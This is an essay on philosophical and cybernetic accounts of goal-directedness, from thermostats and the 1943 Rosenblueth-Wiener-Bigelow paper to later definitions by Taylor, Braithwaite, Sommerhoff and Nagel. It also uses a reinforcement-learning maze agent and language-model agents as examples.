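# Autonomous and Mechanistically Reinterpretable Ends in Goal-Directed Systems

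## Goals, feedback and trained agents: the basic notions

A goal-directed system tends towards some outcome from varied starting points and despite disturbances. Animals looking for food are goal-directed, and so are many machines. A system's *end*, or *goal*, is the outcome its behaviour is for. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether machines have ends in their own right. When people say a machine has a goal, they may be stating a fact about the machine, or they may be using a convenient way to describe its mechanism or the purposes of the people who built and use it.

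The simplest machine in this dispute is the thermostat. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2006) describes it as a device that measures the temperature of a building, compares it with a desired value and switches the heating on or off according to the difference. Suppose the thermostat is set to 20 degrees. The occupant wants a warm room, and would still want one if the thermostat broke. For 20 degrees to be the thermostat's own end, its behaviour would have to be directed at 20 degrees regardless of what the occupant wants or how an observer describes the device.

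A target-seeking torpedo is a slightly harder case. It picks up a signal from a ship and steers by it, so it turns when the ship turns. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, gave it as an example of a machine with an intrinsic purpose. The crew that fired it also had a purpose, but if they change their minds after launch, a torpedo with no radio link will still steer towards the ship. Perhaps the end has then become the torpedo's, or perhaps it is still the crew's and they can no longer withdraw it.

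The third system is a neural network that steers a mouse through a maze on a screen. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such networks to reach a piece of cheese. In one experiment they always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training. When they later put it somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a related network whose training mazes had the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five block at that corner. They found that it sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Nobody wanted a network that seeks the corner, so if the corner is an end at all, it is hard to see whose it could be except the network's. But it may be only a habit left over from training.

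Heylighen and Joslyn (2001), in the Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, define *teleology* as the thesis that natural processes are determined by their future purpose. They contrast it with the mechanistic view, which holds that the cause of a process always lies in its past and that a state that does not exist yet can influence nothing. On this view, a *mechanism* is an arrangement of parts in which the present state brings about the next. For example, we could explain why the furnace came on teleologically, by saying it did so to bring the room to 20 degrees, or mechanistically, by saying the sensor's reading fell below a threshold and closed a switch.

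A *control-theoretic description* is a mechanistic description in terms of a *reference value* (the value to which the system brings the variable it controls), a measured error, and a correction that reduces the error. Engineers also call the reference value a "setpoint", and a control textbook from Pearson treats the two terms as equivalent. The reference value is part of the system's present state. On an old thermostat, it is the position of a dial, and that position, rather than the future warmth of the room, acts on the switch.

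### Negative feedback

Åström and Murray define feedback as a connection between two systems in which each influences the other. A heater with a thermostat changes the temperature of a room, which in turn changes what the heater does. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter of the book *The Things We Do*, explains the idea with the tank of a flush toilet. After a flush, the float drops and opens a valve that lets water in. The rising water lifts the float, which closes the valve. Causation therefore runs in a circle, though each step is an ordinary push or pull.

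This feedback is *negative* because the correction opposes the error, so low water opens the valve. In *positive* feedback, the effect adds to its own cause, as when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker and the sound builds into a howl.

A single line of arithmetic captures negative feedback in its simplest form:

x(t+1) = x(t) + k(g − x(t))

Here x(t) is the controlled variable at step t, such as the temperature of a room, g is the reference value, and k is the strength of the correction. At each step the system measures the error, g − x(t), multiplies it by k and adds the result to the present value. MIT's *First Order Systems* (2024), a set of lecture slides, builds the same loop from two parts. A controller produces an output proportional to the error, and the "plant", the system being controlled, changes its temperature in proportion to that output one step later. Substituting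 the controller's equation into the plant's gives the equation above, where k is the product of the controller's gain, the length of the time step and the responsiveness of the plant.

Subtracting both sides from g shows that the new error is (1 − k) times the old one, so that factor determines whether the error shrinks. Suppose the plant can cool as well as heat, and the room starts at 10 degrees with g at 20, so the first error is 10.

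| Step | Error, k = 0.5 | Error, k = 1.5 | Error, k = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | −5 | −15 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | −1.25 | −33.75 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 50.625 |

With k = 0.5 the error halves at each step and the room warms smoothly towards 20 degrees. With k = 1.5 the error also halves in size but changes sign each time, so the room goes to 25 degrees, then 17.5, then 21.25. With k = 2.5 the room goes to 35 degrees, then −2.5, then 53.75. Each correction is still towards 20, but it is so large that it leaves a bigger error than before.

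The boundary lies at k = 2, where the error flips between 10 and −10 forever. MIT's slides give the stable range as the gains that correspond to k between 0 and 2, and k = 1 as the value that removes the whole error in one step. A real heater has a maximum output, though, and may not be able to supply ten degrees at once. The same three patterns occur in any loop of this sort. For example, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Wall Finder Gains* (2011), an exercise about a system that controls a distance, has students look for gains that produce each of them.

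Real controllers differ from the formula. An ordinary household thermostat, for example, has no k. It runs the heating fully on when the room is too cold and fully off when it is too warm, so the temperature keeps cycling around the reference value. Åström and Murray add that a good thermostat switches off slightly early, because heat continues to arrive after the switch opens.

Proportional correction, the kind in the formula, has a different weakness. Suppose somebody opens a window and the room loses one degree at every step. With k = 0.5, the room now settles at 18 instead of 20, because an error of 2 produces a correction of one degree, which cancels the loss. The reference value is still 20, but an observer with only a thermometer would guess 18. Engineers usually fix this by adding a correction that grows with the accumulated error, so it keeps increasing until no error remains.

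The torpedo fits the same scheme, but with a moving g. Here x is the torpedo's heading and g is the ship's bearing. Because the bearing keeps changing, the torpedo must keep turning to keep the error small. Too strong a correction has the effect shown in the last column of the table. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, receives an even stronger signal to turn back, overshoots further the other way, and eventually misses the light.

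### Networks that learn a policy

The maze network learned its behaviour through training, and nobody wrote a rule like x(t+1) = x(t) + k(g − x(t)) for it. A *neural network* is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. Each of its layers takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple non-linear function to them. The weights, or parameters, determine what the network computes, and training adjusts them. The network that Mini and colleagues studied has about 3.5 million parameters. Its 15 main layers are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small pattern of weights to every part of an image. The network takes a picture of the maze as input and outputs a probability for each possible move.

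Such a network implements a *policy*, the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. A policy can be a simple lookup table, or a thermostat's rule of turning the heat on when it is too cold and off when it is too warm. The maze network is different because it got its policy through *reinforcement learning*, which Sutton and Barto (2018), in the *Introduction* to their textbook on the subject, define as learning how to map situations to actions so as to maximise a numerical reward. The learner is not given the correct moves and has to find out by trial which actions bring reward.

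The scoring rule is the *reward function*. In the maze, it returns a positive number when the mouse reaches the cheese. The weights are more or less arbitrary at first, so the mouse moves haphazardly. When it does reach the cheese, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the moves that led there somewhat more probable in similar situations. A program generates new mazes throughout training, so memorising one route does not help, and the network learns a policy that can solve mazes it has not encountered before.

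The reward function is part of the training program, not the network. The network takes in no reward when it chooses a move, and after training it can run with the reward function deleted. The reward function therefore doesn't do for the network what the dial does for the thermostat. Sutton and Barto come close to suggesting that it does when they write that the reward signal defines the goal, and that the agent's sole objective is to maximise total reward. This is unobjectionable as a definition of the problem that the learning algorithm has to solve, but the trained network keeps only a set of weights that scored well in those mazes. Langosco and colleagues conclude that optimising a system for a reward does not guarantee that it learns to pursue that reward, since it may learn to pursue something that merely coincided with it during training, such as the corner.

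So an engineer who inspects the maze network finds no reference value that anyone wrote down. Some of the numbers inside may function as g, or none may. Although Mini and colleagues could inspect every weight, they had to look for the network's goals by watching its behavior and examining its internal activity.

### How a language model comes to act

A *language model* is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. It becomes an agent when other software connects its output to actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a *harness*. The harness is ordinary code that assembles the model's input, reads its output, runs the tools that the output calls for and keeps track of the current state.

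The cycle is much the same everywhere. In *Aegis* (2025), the model first receives a system prompt, a standing text that can include rules about what it may not do, and then a task. If the task is to remove duplicate entries from a customer list, the model writes a command to open the file, the harness executes it, and the file's contents are added to the text that the model reads next. The model keeps writing commands in this way until it produces an output that ends the run. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025) describes this in reinforcement learning terms, in which the model is the policy, a tool call or a question to the user is an action, and the reply is an observation. When developers train the model on such tasks, a function checks the final result and issues a reward.

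This arrangement has feedback, because the outcome of each action affects the next action, but it has no reference value g to subtract. The closest equivalent is a sentence in the prompt, and training has determined how the model responds to such sentences. The written task and the training reward are therefore two different candidates for the agent's goal, and its behaviour might not follow either exactly.

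### Two kinds of exchange

Discussions of whether such systems have ends of their own tend to conflate two questions. One is whether an outside party can replace the end without changing the rest of the system. This is easy with a thermostat. In the Pearson textbook's example, the setting goes from 55 to 65 degrees Fahrenheit at six in the morning, and the furnace then cycles around the new value while the house and wiring stay the same. Such an end is *substitutable*. A language-model agent's end seems substitutable too, at least on the surface, since a user can type a different task. The maze network has no dial or prompt for changing its end. Its makers could retrain it, but retraining may alter weights throughout the network, making it unclear whether the rest of the system has stayed the same.

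The other question is whether a mechanical description can replace the one that mentions a goal. Instead of saying that the thermostat's goal is 20 degrees, we could say that it measures an error against a reference value of 20 and switches the heating accordingly. If the second statement predicts and explains everything that the first does, the end is *reinterpretable*. The full calculation through the maze network's 3.5 million parameters is also an exact mechanical description, and it gives the probability of every move. It is much less obvious whether someone who had that calculation, but no notion of cheese or corner as a goal, would be missing anything.

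Understanding how a system works need not go together with being able to change its goal. A householder can turn a thermostat's dial without knowing how the thermostat works. An engineer with complete drawings of a torpedo might be able to explain every movement of its rudder but be unable to redirect it once it is in the water.

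## The 1943 definition of purpose as error correction

The idea that a torpedo can have a purpose grew out of work on anti-aircraft guns. In September 1940, while German aircraft were bombing Britain, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, to offer his services (the letter is quoted in Galison's 1994 paper *The Ontology of the Enemy*). Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow then worked on a predictor, a device meant to predict from a plane's path so far where it would be when a shell arrived. Gunners had to aim ahead in this way because planes now flew at an appreciable fraction of the speed of a shell, as Wiener explains in *Cybernetics* (1948). Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, calls the project unsuccessful, but says it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between a current state and an intended one.

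In the gunnery problem, one person usually aimed the gun and another flew the plane, so Wiener and Bigelow needed to describe how people steer things. They decided that feedback was a large part of the answer. When someone picks up a pencil, her nervous system continually receives signals about how far she still is from having picked it up, and her movement reduces that distance without her commanding each muscle individually. Wiener and Bigelow took this idea to the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, and in 1943 the three published a seven-page paper, with no equations, that put the behaviour of machines and animals into one classification.

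### Behaviour from the outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues begin by distinguishing two ways of studying an object. A *behaviouristic* study covers only the object's output (the changes it produces in its surroundings) and how this depends on its input (the outside events that modify it). A *functional* study covers the object's structure and internal organisation. The term "functional" is confusing here because it more often refers to what a thing does. Suppose one thermostat contains a metal strip that bends with heat and another contains a chip. If they switch the heating at the same temperatures, there is no behaviouristic difference between them.

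"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses the behaviouristic method because machines and organisms resemble each other much more from the outside than from the inside. Machines are mostly metal, while organisms are mostly protein. A human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working at the same time, whereas a television receiver of the period handled its picture one point after another.

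They then classify behaviour by a series of two-way splits. Each row of this table splits the class in the last column of the row above.

| Class to divide | Set aside | Kept for the next split |
|---|---|---|
| All behaviour | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird | Active: anything that supplies the energy for its own output |
| Active | Purposeless, or "random": a roulette wheel, a clock, a gun | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo |
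| Purposeful | Without feedback: a snake striking at a frog | With feedback, or "teleological": a machine chasing a moving light |
| With feedback | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse |

Active and passive behaviour differ in their source of energy. An active object may have stored its energy earlier, as a torpedo carries its fuel, but the input must not drive the output directly. A soaring bird steers, but the energy stays in the air around it, so its flight is passive. This has the awkward result that a vulture soaring towards a carcass cannot be behaving purposefully, since only active behaviour can be purposeful. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener revised the scheme in 1950 to allow for passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass.

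The examples of purposeless machines show that a maker's purpose is not enough. Somebody built the clock for a reason, and it runs in an orderly way, but its hands do not move towards any final condition. A gun serves a definite purpose when somebody aims it, but it can also be fired at random. With the torpedo, reaching the ship is part of how the machine itself operates. "Random", the paper's other word for purposeless, is a strange description of a clock. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" concedes that each of its divisions picks out one interesting feature and leaves "an amorphous remainder".

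"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classifies an action as feedback-controlled if signals from the goal change it while it is under way. A snake cannot correct its aim during a strike because the strike ends before nerve impulses can travel from the retina to the brain and on to the muscles. The light-chasing machine can adjust its course as it moves, which helps most when the target is also moving.

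Prediction is ranked in orders, according to how much the animal or machine must foresee. An amoeba simply follows its source. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, which is first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. An anti-aircraft gunner has the same problem with a shell and a plane. Shooting with a bow requires prediction of a still higher order. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because it gets information about place but not time from smell. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that a rat or a dog probably cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction, which may be part of what separates humans from other mammals. They offer no measurements for this ranking, but present it as a possible basis for increasingly complex tests of animal behaviour.

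### What "may be interpreted" means

Most of the philosophical difficulty lies in the distinction between purposeful and purposeless behaviour. Under the 1943 definition, behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. For the torpedo, that condition would be contact with the ship's hull.

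"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" concedes that "may be interpreted" looks too vague to be useful, and defends the concept of purpose by turning to voluntary action. A person who decides to drink from a glass selects a purpose, and the muscular movements follow automatically. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow therefore call the purpose of a voluntary act "a physiological fact" rather than a matter of arbitrary interpretation. They think experimenters who stimulated the motor areas of the brain had failed to explain voluntary movement because the stimulation set off the outgoing pathways without setting off a purpose. They then describe some machines as "intrinsically purposeful" and give the torpedo as an example.

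So within two pages, purpose appears as something an observer reads into behaviour, as a fact about the body, and as a property of certain machines. Whether these are consistent depends on what "may" means in the definition. They are inconsistent if it means only that somebody could interpret the behaviour as directed at a goal. A clock can be interpreted as heading for midnight, but that doesn't make midnight its purpose. "May" could instead mean that the behaviour justifies the interpretation. The torpedo turns whenever the ship turns, which is good evidence that its movement is directed at the ship, while the hands of the clock go past midnight without stopping. In that case, purpose is a real feature of some behaviour, and we detect it by interpreting the behaviour.

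The physiological fact still fits badly with the behaviouristic method, because it concerns what happens inside a person and the method leaves that out. Rosenblueth and Wiener later made the exclusion explicit. In a passage that Nahas quotes from their 1950 article, they insist that we must be able to recognise purpose from the act itself, without studying the structure of the thing that acts. If so, physiology might explain how a person manages to behave purposefully, but it cannot be what makes the behaviour purposeful. The human case also tells us little about the torpedo. That people select purposes shows that the word refers to something in people, but a machine could produce similar behaviour without it. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls its own definition "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but keeps the concept as useful.

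"Intrinsically" is also weaker than it sounds. Since Aristotle, philosophers have contrasted the intrinsic purposes of living things with the extrinsic purpose of something like a knife, which comes from its maker or user. Rosenblueth and colleagues instead contrast the torpedo with a gun, because the torpedo does its own aiming. It would do so even if the purpose belonged entirely to the crew. Nahas complains that this usage makes it unclear what an extrinsic purpose would be, and critics such as Richard Taylor and Hans Jonas raised related objections. The 1943 argument supports the claim that the seeking happens in the torpedo, but it gives no reason to think that the end is autonomous, in the sense of being the torpedo's own regardless of what the crew wants.

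### Error, and purpose without feedback

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" tries to be more precise by narrowing the subject to feedback. It reserves "teleological" for behaviour controlled by an error, the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". That final state corresponds to g, the reference value in the heating loop. But the definition again relies on the word "interpreted", so somebody has to decide what the goal is before the error can be measured.

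In the room with the open window, an observer who took 18 degrees as the goal would find no error, even though the controller was still correcting an error of two degrees. The observer could discover the mistake by closing the window and watching the temperature rise to 20, but not from the original run alone. Checking the dial would reveal the goal immediately, but reading it as the machine's reference value is functional study.

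The paper also uses "goal" in two senses. In the definition, a goal is a final condition, but in the discussion of feedback it sends out signals, so it must be an object, such as the ship. The difference doesn't matter for a torpedo with a ship in front of it, but a thermostat set to 20 degrees has no goal object to send it signals. Nahas recounts that the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry raised a similar difficulty in 1918, which is that a person can hunt for a pin when there is no pin in the room.

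A more direct problem is that, taken literally, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" contradicts itself. It says, "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back," but immediately afterwards describes a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback, which includes the striking snake.

Nahas thinks the trouble is that "feedback" has two meanings here. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" adds that signals from the goal are necessary "at some time". The snake saw the frog before it struck, so a signal started the action, though none corrected it. The authors probably had this kind of signal in mind. But a signal that only starts and aims a movement is not negative feedback as the paper defines it a few lines earlier, where the margin of error controls the behaviour. We can save the claim that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback only by reading "negative feedback"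 as "some information about the target".

Even that does not cover the paper's other example, a machine that somebody has set to hit a luminous object although it is insensitive to light. Only the person who set the machine received a signal from the light. It is hard to see how this machine differs from an aimed gun, which the paper had just classed as purposeless. One could drop the class of purposeful behaviour without feedback, but then a snake's strike would have no purpose, which seems wrong. Perhaps the hunt is a better unit than the strike, since a snake that misses and strikes again corrects its error between strikes. But then whether the behaviour involves feedback depends on how long a stretch of it the observer chooses to consider.

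### Purpose without a cause in the future

Rosenblueth and colleagues thought teleology had been discredited chiefly because people defined it to include a cause that comes after its effect. If a torpedo turns now because it will hit the ship in two minutes, the future hit seems to be moving the rudder. Error correction removes the need for a later cause, because the present error moves the rudder. The explanation of each turn is the same even if the ship escapes.

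Teleology is therefore compatible with determinism. A torpedo's present state and surroundings may determine what it does next as completely as a roulette wheel's state determines where the ball lands. Under the 1943 definition, a system is non-teleological if error does not control its behaviour.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow go further and call purposefulness "quite independent of causality, initial or final". Nahas finds the claim odd and considers three explanations for why they made it. They may have been contrasting one-way causation with the circular causation of a feedback loop, but their claim covers all purposeful behaviour, including the snake's strike, which involves no feedback. They may have meant that talk of purpose describes behaviour without explaining it, which is how the biologist Colin Pittendrigh and others later understood them. Nahas thinks it most likely that they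 assigned causes to the functional study of an object and purposes to the behaviouristic study, so that asking whether a purpose causes something confuses the two. Their closing sentence supports this reading, since it connects causality with "functional" relationships and teleology with behaviour.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" did not need to separate purpose from causation so strongly. The error signal avoids backward causation because it is an ordinary cause in the present, and the paper itself describes signals that modify and guide the object. If purposes had nothing to do with causes, then "it turned in order to hit the ship" could classify the turn but not explain why it happened.

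### The tremor hypothesis

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) compares machines and organisms in order to produce hypotheses, and it contains one about the brain. A machine whose corrections are too strong overshoots by more each time, as the heated room did with k = 2.5. Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether there was any illness in which a person reaching for a pencil does the same. He replied at once that there was one, called *purpose tremor*, and that it often went with injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain.

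A patient with cerebellar damage shows no obvious disturbance at rest. But when a doctor asks him to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings back and forth, more widely as the glass gets closer, until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues found the resemblance to a machine with undamped feedback so vivid that they suggested the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

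In his 1948 book, Wiener adds comparisons that make the hypothesis more specific. Patients with tabes dorsalis, a late effect of syphilis, have lost much of their sense of where their legs are, so they walk with their eyes on the ground and cannot stand up blindfolded. They get too little feedback, and the effect looks quite different from the tremor. In Parkinson's disease, the shaking typically appears at rest and often lessens when the patient attempts a task. Wiener mentions surgeons with the disease who operate quite efficiently. A tremor that appears only during purposeful movement therefore suggests a fault in the loop that controls such movement.

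Wiener called the match "a most significant confirmation". This seems too strong, since the evidence was a resemblance between a known illness and a known fault in machines, and the 1943 paper reports no measurement of delays or correction strengths in any patient. He also described the paper as only a "statement of program" for future experiments, and by 1948 he said more cautiously that the cerebellum probably has some role in proportioning the muscles' response to sensations from the body. If the hypothesis is right, a patient and a machine share a control mechanism, whether or not the machine has an end of its own.

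### Precursors in physiology and psychology

Rosenblueth had worked at Harvard since 1930 with Walter Cannon, the physiologist known for his research on *homeostasis*, the body's regulation of its internal conditions. Homeostasis looks like an obvious source for the 1943 account. Wiener later compared homeostasis to an assembly of thermostats and governors, and noted that a person could hardly survive a permanent change of five degrees in body temperature. Warren McCulloch, another early cybernetician, also connected the two theories in 1950.

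Nahas accepts that Cannon influenced cybernetics but doubts that he inspired its account of purpose. Homeostasis keeps an organism alive, whereas the machines that the cyberneticians built as models of purpose did not maintain themselves. Nearly all the examples in the 1943 paper are of systems that pursue something outside themselves. When Rosenblueth wrote a chapter on homeostasis years later, he did not mention purpose.

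Nahas sees a closer resemblance to what he calls *purposive behaviourism*. Its proponents were American philosophers and psychologists who wanted to keep purpose within a science of behaviour, at a time when John B. Watson and others were breaking behaviour down into its smallest components. Edwin Holt, one of the philosophers, described an imaginary swimming creature in 1915. With one light receptor driving a fin on the opposite side, it can only turn in a circle. With a second receptor and fin in mirror image, it swims towards the light. A further reflex that responds to heat lets it approach something hot and bright without burning itself. Holt located the purpose in the relation between the whole creature and the light, not in any single reflex. The light-chasing machine of 1943 is very similar.

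Wiener could have learned this directly from Holt and Perry, whose Harvard courses he attended between 1911 and 1913. He also corresponded with Perry later. Still, Nahas calls the evidence of influence "limited and circumstantial". The 1943 paper names no behaviourists, and in 1942 Wiener wrote to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane that no behaviourist had ever really understood the possibilities of behaviour.

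These earlier writers had also faced the problem of interpretation. The psychologist Edward Tolman at first held that purpose is present in behaviour itself. His student Zing-Yang Kuo accused him of inferring it, and by 1928 Tolman had conceded the point, though he maintained that the inference was objective. In 1917 Perry used the thermostat as an example of a system that adjusts to changes and so produces a constant result, but he saw no sense in saying that it acts *for the sake of* that result. He thought we can call an animal's actions means and their result an end only when the animal has learned by trying one action after another and keeping those that work. Neither the thermostat nor the torpedo would meet this condition, and the 1943 classification does not divide systems by whether they learn.

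## Which systems count as goal-directed, and which goal they have

Any definition of purpose based only on behaviour, such as the 1943 one, faces two objections. The first is that it counts too many systems as purposeful. If a torpedo heading for a ship has a purpose, a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl may have one too. The second is that it does not determine which goal a system has. A torpedo that hits a ship also reaches a certain spot in the ocean, makes a loud noise and uses up some fuel. A definition could exclude the marble and still not determine whether the torpedo's goal was to hit the ship or to make the noise.

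### The exchange of 1950

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, raised both objections in 1950 in Philosophy of Science, the journal that had published the 1943 paper. A single issue contained his comments, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and his rejoinder.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, examines the 1943 paper's definitions term by term. The 1943 paper defines behaviour as any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings, so a motionless object behaves whenever the things around it move. It defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation with something else, but Taylor notes that it never defines "correlation". In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, so a stone that rolls downhill and stops against a fence has reached a goal. A stricter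 sense requires the relation to be constant, but Taylor's example of that is the hands of a clock, and the 1943 paper calls clocks purposeless.

Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify which goal an inanimate thing has without tacitly bringing in human purposes. For example, we say that the torpedo's goal is to hit the ship partly because we know what navies use torpedoes for.

Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to nearly everything in their paper. They conceded that passive things can behave purposefully, but did not change their position on machines. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their best-known example, in which a car follows a man along a road to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener ask what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. The same description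 fits both cars if both turn when the man turns and speed up when he runs.

This is a good argument against treating the two cars differently on the evidence of their movements. It doesn't help much in deciding which goal the car has, because Rosenblueth and Wiener stipulate that it has "the clear purpose" of running the man down. An observer would have to infer the goal, and for most of the chase the car's movements might be just as consistent with trying to return the man's wallet.

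They also criticised Taylor for not giving his own account of purpose. In his rejoinder, he accepted this but denied that the omission weakened his criticisms. He seems right, since one can show that a definition is too broad without having a better one. He then proposed that behaviour is purposeful when an agent desires something, believes that a certain course of behaviour will bring it about, and behaves accordingly. The belief can be tacit. If a man's chair collapses under him, Taylor would say he had believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

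On this account, the driver has a purpose, and the goal he is pursuing is the one he wants to achieve. The mechanical controls have no purpose unless they too have beliefs and desires. Taylor grants that we normally have to infer other people's purposes, though we can know our own without watching ourselves. So he could agree with Rosenblueth and Wiener about much of the evidence for purposes while disagreeing about what purposes are.

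But Taylor's definition leaves out a great deal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes how the philosopher Ernest Nagel criticised accounts of this type, which he called "intentional", because they cannot make sense of goals in organisms that have no beliefs, in parts of organisms, or in machines. In 1976 Andrew Woodfield had defended an intentional account that also included a broader notion of a goal, covering any process that comes from an inner state suitably like wanting. Nagel objected that a tadpole turns into a frog without any inner state that usefully resembles a desire, and Okasha thinks this objection is strong.

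### Final conditions that nothing aims at

Hans Jonas, a philosopher who published a critique of cybernetics in 1953, attacked the phrase "final condition", using a clock and a planet as examples. A wound clock does have a final condition, because it stops when its spring has run down, but nobody supposes that it was running in order to stop. A planet goes round its star for billions of years without arriving anywhere. Whether a motion has a last stage seems to have little to do with whether it has a purpose. Jonas argued that if a goal is simply the condition in which a process ends, death or maximum entropy would become the goal of all behaviour. (Maximum entropy is the state in which a system has evened out its differences in temperature and pressure, and can do no more work.)

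An obvious response is to require that a system correct towards its goal as well as finish there. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, McShea and Babcock (2024) compare a thrown ball with a bacterium climbing a food gradient. The ball does not return to its original path if wind deflects it. The bacterium is also deflected all the time, but it recovers and continues, on average, towards more food. They call this recovery *persistence*. The bacterium can also start climbing from any point in the gradient, which they call *plasticity*. They credit both ideas to Nagel and to Gerd Sommerhoff, a theorist of biology.

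Planets are not persistent in this sense, because if a passing star shifts a planet's orbit, the planet stays in the new one. But Jonas's main objection still holds. Gas in a sealed flask reaches equilibrium from any starting arrangement, and returns to it if someone shakes the flask. Death is an even stronger counterexample to the definition, since animals reach it from every starting point, by many routes, and despite veterinary care.

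Israel Scheffler's "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959) returned to the problem of the absent goal-object, which Perry had raised with his missing pin. Suppose a cat crouches at a mousehole with no mouse behind it. We would still say the cat is waiting for a mouse, but a nonexistent mouse cannot send the signals that Rosenblueth and colleagues require. We could instead treat the goal as the state of having a mouse, as we do with the thermostat's 20 degrees. But this cat never reaches that state, so we need some other fact about the cat to make that state its goal.

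Scheffler also raised the problem of multiple goals. Suppose the owner puts down cream whenever she finds her cat at the mouse hole. Crouching there then leads to mice in some circumstances and to cream in others, and anyone who defines goals by results has to explain why the cat is waiting for one and not the other.

### Three stricter definitions

R. B. Braithwaite, a British philosopher, had already given an account that deals with the empty mousehole. In *Scientific Explanation* (1953) he defined plasticity using conditions that a system might meet, not only the ones it does meet. Let s be the initial state of the system and f the conditions it encounters on the way, such as obstacles or the movements of prey. Together they determine a chain of events. The set of conditions under which this chain ends in a goal G is

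V(G) = {f : s and f together lead to G}

Braithwaite calls this set the *variancy*. Behaviour is plastic with respect to G if the variancy has more than one member. The empty mousehole is outside V(mouse), but V(mouse) still contains many conditions, in which a mouse comes out sooner or later, to the left or to the right. The cat can therefore be after a mouse even when the hole is empty.

But V(cream) also has many members, so the cat's behaviour is plastic with respect to both. V(death) contains every condition. Braithwaite also thought a teleological explanation was worth giving only when we know the variancy from past experience, rather than by deducing it from the mechanism. This requirement rules out the pendulum for a physicist, but not for somebody who has watched pendulums and never studied mechanics. Similarly, a physiologist who worked out exactly how a woodpecker hunts would no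 longer have any use for saying that it was looking for grubs. The requirement therefore seems to be about what we know rather than about the pendulum or the bird.

Sommerhoff's *directive correlation*, from *Analytical Biology* (1950), is more demanding. Consider an anti-aircraft gun. At an initial time, the plane is on some course c. This has two effects a little later: it determines where the plane is, e(c), and, through the gunner's instruments, where the gun sends its shell, r(c). The goal G is a hit. The response is directively correlated with the environment, with respect to G, if the following hold over some range of possible courses:

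1. Both r(c) and e(c) change when c changes.
2. For every c in the range, r(c) together with e(c) leads to G.
3. If c and c′ are different, r(c) together with e(c′) does not lead to G.

So the gun hits the plane whichever course the plane takes, but would miss if the gunner aimed for one course while it flew another. Sommerhoff also requires r and e to be independent, meaning that no law of nature lets the value of one at a given moment determine the value of the other.

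The third condition rules out death as a goal. An animal eventually dies whether it responds correctly to a predator or treats it as food. Since mismatched pairs lead to death as reliably as matched ones, there is no directive correlation with respect to death. The condition may also rule out the cream. If the owner brings the cream to wherever the cat is, she matches her behaviour to the cat's, and the cat has not adjusted to anything. The empty mousehole is harder for Sommerhoff, because there is no mouse for the cat's position to match. He would have to say that cats of this kind match their positions to mice when there are any.

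Directive correlation does not rule out every rival goal, though. If the cat catches the mouse, it will also have a full stomach, and there will be one fewer mouse in the house. All three results depend on the same match between the cat's pounce and the mouse's position. Okasha discusses such sequences, in which behaviour leads to one result and that result leads to another. He suspects that singling out one result as *the* goal is partly a convention about how to divide a causal chain.

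When two results are only correlated, an experiment can sometimes separate them. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. Experiments with artificial light show that the plankton keep the light around them roughly constant, so he took that to be their goal. He thought the function of this behaviour, the benefit for which it exists, was a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha points out that the benefit is more likely something like avoiding predators, but he agrees that keeping the light constant can be the goal while something correlated with it is the function.

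Nagel's account, in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and a pair of 1977 articles, applies more naturally to systems that maintain a state. Suppose variables A, B and C determine whether a system is in state G. For the system to count as directed towards G, B or C must change to compensate when A changes enough to take the system out of G. His favourite biological example is the water content of mammals' blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives a simplified version, in which drinking or sweating changes the rates at which an animal's kidneys remove water from the blood and its muscles release water into it, until the level is back near 90 per cent.

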